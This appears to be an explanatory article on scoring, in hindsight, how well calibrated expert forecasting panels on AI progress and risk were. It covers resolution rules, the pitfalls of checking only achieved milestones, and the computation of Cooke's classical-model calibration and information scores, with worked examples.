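# Judging in hindsight whether expert panels on AI risk were well calibrated

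## What it means for an expert panel to be well calibrated

An expert panel on AI risk is a group of people whom researchers ask when artificial intelligence will reach given abilities, what it will do to society, and how likely it is to cause great harm. The panellists answer with probabilities, or with dates and amounts that have probabilities attached. A panel is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Calibration therefore can't be judged from a single forecast. People often confuse it with being close to the truth on a particular question, or with saying something informative.

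Analysts assess a panel's calibration by measuring how well the experts' stated probabilities fit the facts, without changing the experts' answers. Colson and Cooke (2018) warn in *Expert Elicitation*, a review of methods for collecting and checking expert judgments, that the word may lead readers to think analysts adjust experts the way technicians adjust a thermometer until its readings are correct.

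### Probabilities, quantiles and credible ranges

Some forecasting questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a government will ban a certain use of AI by the end of 2030. The forecast is then one number, the probability of a yes. Other questions ask for a quantity, such as a company's revenue, a score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems), or the year in which a machine will first do a certain job. A best guess doesn't show how sure the expert is, so analysts ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the true answer has a stated chance, such as 90%, of falling below.

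Suppose an expert forecasts a company's revenue for next year and gives $8 billion as the 5th percentile, $15 billion as the 50th and $40 billion as the 95th. The expert sees one chance in twenty that revenue will be below $8 billion, even odds that it will be above or below $15 billion (the median), and one chance in twenty that it will exceed $40 billion. The interval from $8 billion to $40 billion is a 90% credible range. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall inside such ranges nine times in ten across many questions. Engineering studies usually use these three percentiles, though Colson and Cooke note that some analysts add the 25th and 75th, which bound a 50% range.

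Dates work the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked half of the respondents for the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Those years are quantiles of an arrival date, and the first and last enclose an 80% credible range. The other half gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats produce three points on a curve of cumulative probability over time, and the surveyors fitted a smooth probability distribution to each person's points.

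Colson and Cooke treat an expert's quantiles as a statistical hypothesis, which evidence can contradict. Once analysts know the true values for several questions, they can count how many fell below the expert's 5th percentile, how many fell between the 5th percentile and the median, and so on, then compare those counts with what the quantiles imply. No one can check whether the quantiles match the expert's private beliefs, because the only way to learn those beliefs is to ask the expert.

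### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

Accuracy on a single question is how close the forecast came to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, forecasters commonly measure it with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09, if the event occurs and 0.7 squared, or 0.49, if it does not. For a quantity, one can take the distance between the median and the true value. Both measures describe a single forecast, so a lucky guess can score well.

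Informativeness is how far a forecast narrows things down, which is different from calibration. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events will occur, and a forecaster knows only this base rate, the share of events of a given kind that happen in general. The forecaster gives every event a 20% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of the events happen, but they don't help anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. A colleague studies the cases and gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, but has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones and so gets a better average Brier score, 0.07 compared with 0.16.

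Experts can use the same evasion when estimating quantities, by giving very wide ranges. Colson and Cooke give the example of an unknown proportion, such as the share of a population exposed to some hazard. A 90% range from 0.03 to 0.90 excludes almost nothing, whereas a range from 0.05 to 0.10 could guide a decision. An AI researcher's forecast that human-level machines will arrive between next year and 2200 is similarly hard to fault but of little use. An expert could even achieve good calibration without knowledge by giving absurdly wide 90% ranges on nine questions and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth, since the ranges would then contain the true value nine times in ten.

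However, narrow ranges have no value by themselves. An expert whose narrow ranges keep missing the truth is overconfident, and anyone who relies on those ranges will prepare for the wrong futures. Engineers therefore consider informativeness only alongside calibration, and between two equally well-calibrated experts they prefer the one with the narrower ranges.

### Bad luck and bad judgment

An expert who gave 10% to an event that then occurred may have been exactly right, though commentators tend to say the expert was wrong. Events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so a calibrated forecaster who makes many such forecasts should expect some of the events to occur. If an expert gave 10% to each of fifty unrelated events and none occurred, those probabilities were probably too high, because there would be only about a half-percent chance of that outcome if they were correct.

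Too many surprises, meaning true values that fall outside an expert's ranges, can count against the expert. Colson and Cooke work through a case in which an expert has given 90% ranges for ten questions. On average, one true value should fall outside its range. A perfectly calibrated expert would still miss three or more with probability 0.07, so an analyst who dismissed every expert with at least three misses would dismiss 7% of the perfectly calibrated ones. The probability drops to 0.01 for four or more misses and 0.002 for five or more. The calibration score in the classical model, Cooke's method for grading experts, is based on this kind of probability.

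A single outcome provides some evidence about how good a forecast was. If one expert gave an event a 10% chance and another gave it 90%, its occurrence favours the second expert's forecast by nine to one on that question. The lower the stated probability, the more the event's occurrence counts against the forecast, so a forecast of one in 10,000 would look far worse than a forecast of one in ten.

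The arithmetic also assumes that the questions are independent, which is hard to achieve in AI. One advance in training methods can raise scores on mathematics, programming and computer-use tests within the same few months. An expert who didn't foresee the advance will then be wrong on the questions about all three, and an analyst who counts each miss separately will mistake one error of judgment for several.

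Analysts can score each panel member's calibration, or they can merge the members' distributions into one and score that, and the results may differ a good deal. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2035, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2060. A simple average of the two gives each period a chance of about 45%. This average may be better calibrated than either expert if both are overconfident, but it can be too vague if both are well calibrated. The experts' uncertainty about the future is also different from the surveyors' uncertainty about what the experts think. Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence band around their average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because the researchers had come to agree. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of average opinion,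 but it doesn't make that opinion more likely to be true.

### Why engineers began to score experts

The practice of grading experts grew out of nuclear safety, where the event that mattered most had never happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, while conceding that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Later estimates varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that one contractor in the 1960s could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, while a rival estimate ranged from one in 100 million down to one in 10 quadrillion. In a dispute over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed, the manufacturer General Electric estimated about one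 in 400 trillion, and the Commission's staff estimated one in 1,000. Establishing such small probabilities by observation would have taken generations of reactor operation.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, tried to get around the problem by breaking an accident into parts. Its leader, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of pumps, valves and switches combine to make a whole system fail. Engineers had too little data on such components, so they filled the gaps with judgment. According to *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change…and conversely* (Cooke, 2012), the study's appendix on failure data contains estimates by 30 experts of the failure rates of 61 components, with many entries missing. The appendix itself, *Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor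 Safety Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), says its data sources agreed only to within a factor of 10 to 100 at best. The study team dealt with this spread by giving each failure rate a 90% range with 5% and 95% bounds, the format that expert studies still use.

Such large differences made it unclear whom to believe. In 1979 an independent review committee concluded that the study's uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, and the Commission withdrew its support for the overall risk estimate. The committee still endorsed the use of expert judgment. In the next large American study, published in 1991, analysts trained the experts to state probabilities and weighted them equally, but Cooke observes that nobody checked whether the training had worked.

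A joint US and European programme provided the check between 1990 and 2000, drawing on 69 experts in nine panels. Its analysts asked each expert two kinds of question. Target questions are those the study exists to answer, and no one can yet verify the answers. Calibration questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or soon will. Cooke and two colleagues had proposed this procedure in 1988, and it became the classical model.

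The procedure depends on performance on calibration questions predicting performance on target questions. Colson and Cooke accept that people in the field will reject any weights based on calibration questions if they doubt this link. They also rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on these than anyone else and their answers do not predict how they perform in their own subject. For AI, the two kinds of question can be far apart, since a target question may concern a catastrophe by 2100, while the questions with known answers concern test scores, products and revenues over a few years.

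### The panels and the tasks

Four bodies of expert forecasts on AI are now old enough, at least in part, to compare with events.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its first three rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 people took part in the 2023 round. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

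In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The superforecasters had been chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to learn whether people who are accurate on short-run questions tend to hold particular views about long-run risk. The classical model depends on the same step from checkable to uncheckable questions.

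The AI Digest survey for 2025 collected predictions from 421 volunteers about where AI would stand at the end of that year. According to a participant's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, five questions were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public concern. The respondents were experts only in a loose sense. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less.

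The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has answered new questions in successive waves since summer 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts its membership at more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Because the panel can return to a question, as it did in its eighth wave, its forecasts also record how members revise their views.

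Researchers have barely started to check such forecasts systematically. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast is resolved when someone decides, by a stated rule, what the true answer to the question was. The first task is therefore to resolve and score as many past forecasts as the records allow. Analysts can then use the scores to look for better designs, by comparing ways of wording questions and of letting experts confer. The last task is to set weights for forecasts that are still open. Analysts must choose between equal weights, which ignore the track record, and performance weights, which give more weight to experts who scored well on calibration questions.

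## Turning past expert statements into questions that can be scored

Few published forecasts about AI are ready to score. An expert may have named no date, used a word such as "feasible" that outsiders can't check, or relied on a test that its makers later changed. An analyst has to turn each statement into a question with a definite answer, and careless choices here can make a well-calibrated panel look badly wrong. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to rate what the field should study for their research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*. Checking forecasts that had only partly come due was among the highest priorities.

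### Choosing and recording the statements

The analyst should choose the statements before looking up any outcomes. People remember spectacular failures and unlikely successes, so a collection assembled from memory is weak evidence of how well calibrated a panel was. A safer method is to choose a source and include everything in it that meets a stated condition, such as every milestone in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. If that is too much work, a random sample is better than a selection of the interesting cases.

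For each statement, the analyst records the date, the exact wording, the quantity, and the quantiles or probabilities. Sometimes the date has to be exact to the day. The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and in those weeks OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best was 2%, so a forecast of 30% for the end of 2025 went from bold in early December to cautious in January. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3's score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

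Paraphrasing a forecast can change the quantity it refers to. In November 2025, a reader of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the post that launched the panel, objected to how the panel's report presented some answers. Respondents had predicted what share of votes a scenario would get, but the report gave that share as the scenario's probability. A forecaster may expect a scenario to win most of the votes and still think it improbable. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

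### Writing the resolution rule

A resolution rule defines the event, the deadline, the source that decides, and how to measure the result. The analyst writes it before searching for the answer. Even a small condition can change whether a result counts. OpenAI reported that an early version of o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, but the model had five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count the score in their survey because programmers at work generally have no hidden tests to tell them which of five attempts is right. Epoch AI's later account of the survey still lists 71.7% as the starting point for people who answered after the o3 announcement.

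When a forecast is vaguely worded, its score depends on how the scorer reads it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who graded his own forecasts, had given a 60% probability to progress in the video game StarCraft through deep learning. He marked the forecast false, but conceded that it had come true on a somewhat plausible reading. Its Brier score is 0.36 if it was false and 0.16 if it was true. When the wording allows two readings, the analyst should write both down, choose the one a neutral reader would have chosen at the time, and report whether the other would change the panel's score.

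A resolution rule can also be easy to apply but measure the wrong thing. One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to resolve it in 2030. Anyone will be able to check what Bostrom has said, but forecasters had to predict his opinions and willingness to speak as well as the state of the technology.

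### Sorting the outcomes

Each forecast then goes into one of four groups: the event happened in time, the deadline passed without it, the deadline is still ahead, or the outcome is unclear. Forecasts from a single set of quantiles can fall into different groups. Suppose an expert in 2015 gave a milestone a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2035, and the milestone still has not been reached. The deadlines for the 10% and 50% forecasts have passed without it, and the 90% forecast is still open.

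Two people should resolve every question independently, ideally without seeing the probabilities or who gave them, because even carefully written questions produce disagreement. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents resolved 1,499 questions that other agents had already screened for ambiguity, and they disagreed on 131. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while pairs with different instructions disagreed on 100 or more. Resolvers who work in the same way probably share some mistakes, so each person should look for evidence separately.

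An expert forecaster rechecked 100 of the questions, chosen randomly, and found four errors. Two were wrong answers. In the other two, the agents had answered yes or no when they should have annulled the question (cancelled it without a result). The three agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, partly because they took search snippets at face value. Human resolvers also need explicit permission to answer "unclear". The forecasting site Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, so an audit of loosely worded old statements that finds no unclear cases is suspect.

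Resolving a question carefully took the human checker 13 minutes. At that rate, two people who each check the same 100 statements would need about 43 hours in total, a manageable amount of time for most research groups.

Resolvers should also have no stake in the result. Eli Lifland resolved the questions in the AI Digest survey and chose its scoring method, but was also one of the forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. That removes the temptation to win publicly, but a resolver who made no forecasts would be better.

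### Why counting only achieved milestones misleads

Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert forecasts 20 milestones, giving each a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a median year of 2040. About five should have happened by the end of 2026. An analyst who compares only those five with their medians will find that each came at least 14 years early, and will wrongly conclude that the expert's forecasts were far too late. The comparison leaves out the other 15 milestones, about ten of which should happen after 2040.

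Counting only achieved milestones always makes experts look too slow while their median years lie in the future, because anything that has already happened must have come early. The 14-year gap therefore can't distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one. Each achieved milestone would show the same gap if 12 of the 20 had happened, and in that case the expert really would have been too slow.

The remedy is to score every forecast at one fixed date, including forecasts for milestones that nobody reached. The expert in the example expected five milestones to be reached by the end of 2026. If the expert is calibrated and the milestones are independent, between two and eight would be reached about 93% of the time, and ten or more about 1.4% of the time. Correlated outcomes would widen that spread.

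*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2016 survey of AI researchers, found that two of the 2016 milestones had been reached. An AI system beat the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020, although the 2016 respondents had given a 50% chance of this happening by late 2033. Another beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the respondents' median forecast. On average, these two milestones were reached almost eight years earlier than forecast. But the respondents' forecasts for all the milestones implied that 3.92 would be reached by 1 January 2022, so if anything they had expected faster progress than occurred. The difference was not statistically significant, as the 95% interval around the forecast ran from one to seven.

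Deadlines can bring the same bias back. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true at any time before then, but can fail only when 2030 ends. The Forecasting Research Institute has outcomes for 38 of its tournament's 172 questions and expects the next wave in 2030. An analyst who adds the 2030 questions as they come true will over-represent events that happened. The analyst should wait until the whole group reaches its deadline, unless the forecasters also gave probabilities for an earlier date.

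Scoring at a fixed date often requires a probability that the expert never stated. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, needed probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. When respondents had given 10% at three years and 50% at ten, Levermore rounded down to 10% and noted that this was unfair to them. A straight line between the two points gives about 24%. Zhang and colleagues instead used a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that the 2023 surveyors also fitted. It assumes that every milestone will eventually happen, though some respondents may believe that one never will.

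Scoring at a fixed date also penalizes near misses heavily. If an expert gives an event a high chance of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecast counts as a failure. With a fitted curve, the analyst can score the forecast at several dates chosen in advance and see whether the verdict depends on a few days' difference.

### Feasible, demonstrated and undisclosed

The AI researcher surveys concern what is possible, whether or not anyone has done it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do so. A public demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but the absence of one proves little, because laboratories may have been able to do the task but kept quiet or never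 tried.

Levermore treated a public demonstration by February 2023 as evidence that the task had been feasible a year earlier. By this test 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, but Levermore's 90% range for the true number was 7 to 15. That uncertainty comes entirely from deciding which milestones had been met. The test probably undercounts successes, which makes the experts' forecasts look earlier relative to actual progress than they were. The shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found may have the same cause, since they also compared public achievements with forecasts of feasibility. For their own 2019 survey, they changed the wording to "achieved and made public" so that later analysts could resolve the forecasts more objectively.

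Asking when AI will publicly achieve something makes a forecast checkable, but it also requires experts to predict what laboratories will choose to attempt and publish, as well as what they can do. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, for fear of scrutiny. Analysts should therefore separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of public achievement, because a later date for public achievement doesn't necessarily mean that experts have lost confidence in the technology.

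### Benchmarks and categories that change

A forecast of a benchmark score can be hard to resolve because the test may change before the deadline. OSWorld measures how well AI systems carry out ordinary tasks on a computer. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 update changed most of the benchmark's tasks, and that about a tenth of them depend on live web pages. Forecasters who started from the 2024 score were therefore predicting a result on a partly different test. Epoch AI also raised the year-end OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which is a good reason to keep a dated log of every resolution.

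The survey's organisers tied the Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 version, so that later changes to the benchmark wouldn't affect it. They had less control over RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The best available result on RE-Bench covered only five of its seven machine-learning research problems. On FrontierMath, the starting figure came from OpenAI's internal tests and the final one from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. For o3, Epoch AI's highest figure was 18.7%, while OpenAI had reported roughly 25%. A good rule specifies the version, the evaluator, and what to do if either is no longer available.

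A question can become impossible to score if a company drops the measure it depends on. One AI Digest question relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous abilities from Low to Critical. Respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a system that scored High or above on persuasion before any safety measures were applied. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a new framework without a persuasion category, and the organisers eventually gave the question no result.

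Another analyst could have read the question literally and defended resolving it no, because OpenAI reported no such score by the deadline. The respondents' median probability of 40% would then give a Brier score of 0.16, while the 15% forecast shown on Metaculus' copy of the question, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, would give 0.02. Leaving the question out erases that difference, but it is still the better choice, since respondents were forecasting the abilities of AI systems and few can have meant to predict that OpenAI would stop rating them. The analyst should apply the same principle to every such case, and show how the panel's score would change if the unclear questions had resolved yes or no.

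The matching question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to be consistent. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous as well, because the new framework tracked those dangers differently, but it was eventually resolved as yes. Epoch AI explains that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the old standard for a High score. Both decisions are reasonable, but if the organisers had written a rule for replaced categories in advance, they would not have had to make these decisions after seeing the evidence.

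### The outdated revenue baseline

Sometimes the organisers' material misleads the experts. The AI Digest survey included a forecast of the combined annualised revenue (the latest monthly revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey page listed recent figures that add up to $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure, $3.6 billion, dated from August 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion, and Epoch AI puts the true combined starting point at about $6.4 billion.

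The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. To estimate how much of the miss came from the outdated baseline, we can redo the forecast with the correct figure. Epoch AI assumes a tripling in a year, the upper end of the growth rates many respondents mentioned, and gets $19.2 billion. Using the growth implied by the median forecast, about 3.4 times, gives nearly $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore explains between a fifth and two fifths of the shortfall, and the rest came from respondents underestimating growth.

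The analyst should still score the forecast as the experts gave it, against the true outcome, because adjusting answers afterwards can lead to wishful corrections. They should also record the printed baseline next to the question, so readers can see which errors the organisers encouraged. The Cybench question had a similar fault, because the survey page listed 35% as the best score although a US government institute had already measured 45%.

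The revenue question also had to be adjusted after the survey closed, because xAI bought the social network X, whose revenue has little to do with AI. The organisers decided to estimate the AI-related part of xAI's revenue. This kept to the purpose of the question but replaced a published number with a judgment.

### Statements that give no probability

Many expert statements contain no number. Brundage observed that scoring such forecasts means putting numbers on one's implicit confidence after the fact, and suggested that having other people assign them might reduce bias. Several readers can each assign a number independently, using the original text with the author's name removed. They should do this before anyone resolves the question, though they will already know the outcome of famous predictions. Asking the expert today is worse, since few people can recall how sure they were before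 they learned the answer.

The same word can stand for different probabilities, even within one survey. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts defined "likely" as 61–80% in a question about whether AI could rapidly speed up technological progress, and as 60–90% in a question about whether users will be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Where a source gives a range like this, an analyst can score both ends. Under the wider definition, a "likely" event gets a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.16 if it happens, and between 0.36 and 0.81 if it doesn't. If a panel's ranking depends on which end the analyst picks, the analyst can't use the statements to rank it.

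A bare date, such as "human-level AI by 2035", may be a median, a best guess or a date by which the expert feels nearly certain. An analyst who treats a collection of such dates as medians should expect about half of the events to happen by their dates if the experts were well calibrated. The actual share can show whether the dates tended to be too early or too late, but not whether the experts were overconfident. Statements that something "could" or "might" happen are compatible with any outcome, so the analyst should leave them unscored and report how many there were.

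## Computing the scores with the classical model

Once the calibration questions have answers, the classical model gives each expert two scores. The statistical accuracy score measures how well the expert's probabilities fit the outcomes, and the information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. If the statistical accuracy score meets a minimum, the product of the two scores determines the expert's weight on the target questions.

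### The statistical accuracy score

An expert who states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile divides the possible values of a quantity into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95th percentile, and above it. If the percentiles are right, the true value falls into these bins with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N questions, the analyst counts the true values in each bin and divides by N. This gives the observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The analyst then measures how far the shares are from the stated probabilities, using a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

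I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The sum runs over the four bins, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin contributes zero. The divergence is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as the differences between them increase.

The number of questions matters too, because forty surprises in a hundred questions are much stronger evidence against an expert than four in ten. The classical model therefore multiplies the divergence by 2N. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The statistical accuracy score is the upper tail of that distribution:

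C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N · I(s, p)).

C is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would show a mismatch at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It isn't the probability that the expert is right. The same calculation works for other percentiles. For the 10%, 50% and 90% points in the surveys of AI researchers, p would be (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10).

### Two experts and ten questions

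Suppose two experts forecast ten quantities, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, where a higher value means faster progress. Expert B expects slow progress. The table shows where the true values fell and how much each bin adds to the divergence.

| Bin | Stated probability | A: true values | A: s ln(s/p) | B: true values | B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5th percentile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0693 | 0 | 0 |
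| 5th percentile to median | 0.45 | 4 | −0.0471 | 2 | −0.1622 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 0.45 | 5 | 0.0527 | 4 | −0.0471 |
| Above 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.8318 |
| Divergence I | | | 0.0749 | | 0.6225 |
| 2N · I | | | 1.50 | | 12.45 |
| Statistical accuracy score | | | 0.68 | | 0.006 |

B's low score comes almost entirely from the four values above the 95th percentile, where B's own probabilities implied an average of 0.5. Low scores like this are common. In *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, Cooke found that only 140 of 530 experts in 49 studies after 2006 scored above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

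*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) shows by simulation that ten questions are too few for the chi-square curve to fit closely. It also points out that nobody can get a perfect score on ten questions, because that would require half a true value in each outer bin. The best possible split across the bins is 1, 4, 4, 1, which scores 0.83. Working through every possible set of ten outcomes gives exact probabilities of 0.93 for A and 0.0056 for B. The approximation therefore makes little difference for B, but it obscures that A did about as well as ten questions allow.

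Differences between high scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except for four medians. One expert's four medians equaled the true values exactly, and the scoring rule counts such values as falling below the median. That expert scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83 with worse guesses. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to read the scores as rough levels, but the weights use the exact numbers, so the second expert would get more than twice the weight of the first if their information scores were equal.

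### The information score

To measure how concentrated an expert's answer is, the analyst needs a full distribution, but three percentiles don't define one. The classical model spreads the probability evenly within each bin, which adds as little as possible to what the expert stated. The outer bins also need end points, which come from the question's background range. This is the smallest interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and the true value, if known, usually extended by 10% of its length at both ends.

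Let rₖ be the share of the background range that bin k covers. The expert's information on one question is

Inf = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the information score is the average over the calibration questions. It would be zero for an expert whose distribution was flat across the whole background range.

The revenue forecast from earlier had percentiles of $8 billion, $15 billion and $40 billion. If the panel's lowest percentile is $6 billion and its highest is $56 billion, and the true value lies between them, the background range runs from $1 billion to $61 billion. The forecast's four bins cover about 12%, 12%, 42% and 35% of that range, which gives the expert an information score of 0.50. If the panel's highest percentile were $106 billion instead, the background range would run from zero to $116 billion, after the analyst cuts off the impossible negative revenues, and the same forecast would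 score 1.09. Because an expert's score depends on the other experts' percentiles, analysts can't compare information scores between panels.

A high information score doesn't always mean a narrow range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of about 1.15. Hanea and Nane show that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 give almost the same score, although the 90% range is three times as wide, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. Hanea and Nane recommend a background distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale when experts' answers span more than four orders of magnitude.

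### From scores to weights

The weight of expert e, before the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, is

wₑ = Cₑ · Infₑ if Cₑ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is the cutoff. Suppose A's information score is 0.8 and B's is 1.6. With a cutoff low enough to keep both, A's product is 0.546 and B's is 0.0096, so A gets about 98% of the weight.

Cooke's rule of thumb is that halving a range roughly doubles its information, so B's ranges are about half as wide as A's. That can't offset a statistical accuracy score more than a hundred times lower. Cooke designed the product of the two scores to work this way. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

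The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Cooke calls this combined distribution a decision maker, and the analyst can score it on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. To choose the cutoff, the analyst forms a combined distribution for each candidate cutoff and keeps the one with the highest product of statistical accuracy and information. Only the experts' own scores need to be tried as cutoffs, because a cutoff between two scores gives the same result as one of them. With A and B, the two candidates are A alone and both together. Because the analyst uses the same questions to set the weights and test the result, a good score here is weaker evidence than a good score on new questions.

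Optimising the cutoff often leaves one or two experts with all the weight. The others still affect the result, because their percentiles help set the background ranges. Hanea and Nane give an example from a study of melting ice sheets in which two experts had all the weight. Removing a third expert, with zero weight, lowered the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

The formula above produces global weights, which are the same for every question. Item weights replace the expert's average information score with their information score on each question. An analyst can compute this score for a target question because it doesn't depend on the true answer. An expert who knows little about a topic can then give a wide range and lose influence on that question only. This works if experts can tell what they know from what they don't, and Cooke has only anecdotal evidence that training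 helps them do so. An expert with a very low statistical accuracy score gains almost nothing from item weights.

### Why honest answers pay in the long run

A badly designed score can reward experts for misstating their beliefs. Suppose an organiser pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance would expect to earn 0.58 units by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 units by claiming to be certain. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can maximise their expected score only by stating their true beliefs. Cooke (2016) proves in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that the weights in the classical model have this property as the number of questions grows without limit.

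Experts who state their true percentiles expect the observed shares to settle at p. 2N · I then keeps roughly the same chi-square distribution however many questions there are, and the statistical accuracy score averages about one half. Experts who narrow their ranges to look better informed expect the shares to settle at values other than p. The divergence then approaches a positive number, so 2N · I grows in proportion to N and the score falls towards zero. The information score can't make up for this if it stays within fixed bounds, as the proof assumes.

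An expert's 90% ranges might be so narrow that 15% of the true values fall below them and 15% above. If the outcomes match those proportions exactly, the expert scores 0.10 with 20 questions and about one in a million with 100. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a study with only 10 or 20 questions, and critics of the model have objected that its calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

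An analyst could skip the formula and search for the weights that give the best combined score. Cooke rejects this because such weights generally don't reflect how well each expert performed. Experts could also try to gain influence by skewing their answers.

### When one trend drives many questions

The method's weakest point is that the chi-square calculation treats the questions as independent, even though they are affected by shared trends in AI. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 AI model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in the scores. In a related analysis, the models' release dates explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of release date reduced that factor's share of the common variance by only 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%.

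Choosing benchmarks from different subjects reduces the correlation between them only modestly. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within a category. These figures measure how similarly models rank on different tests, but the score depends on whether an expert's errors are correlated. An expert who foresaw the general trend could have nearly independent errors even on closely related benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

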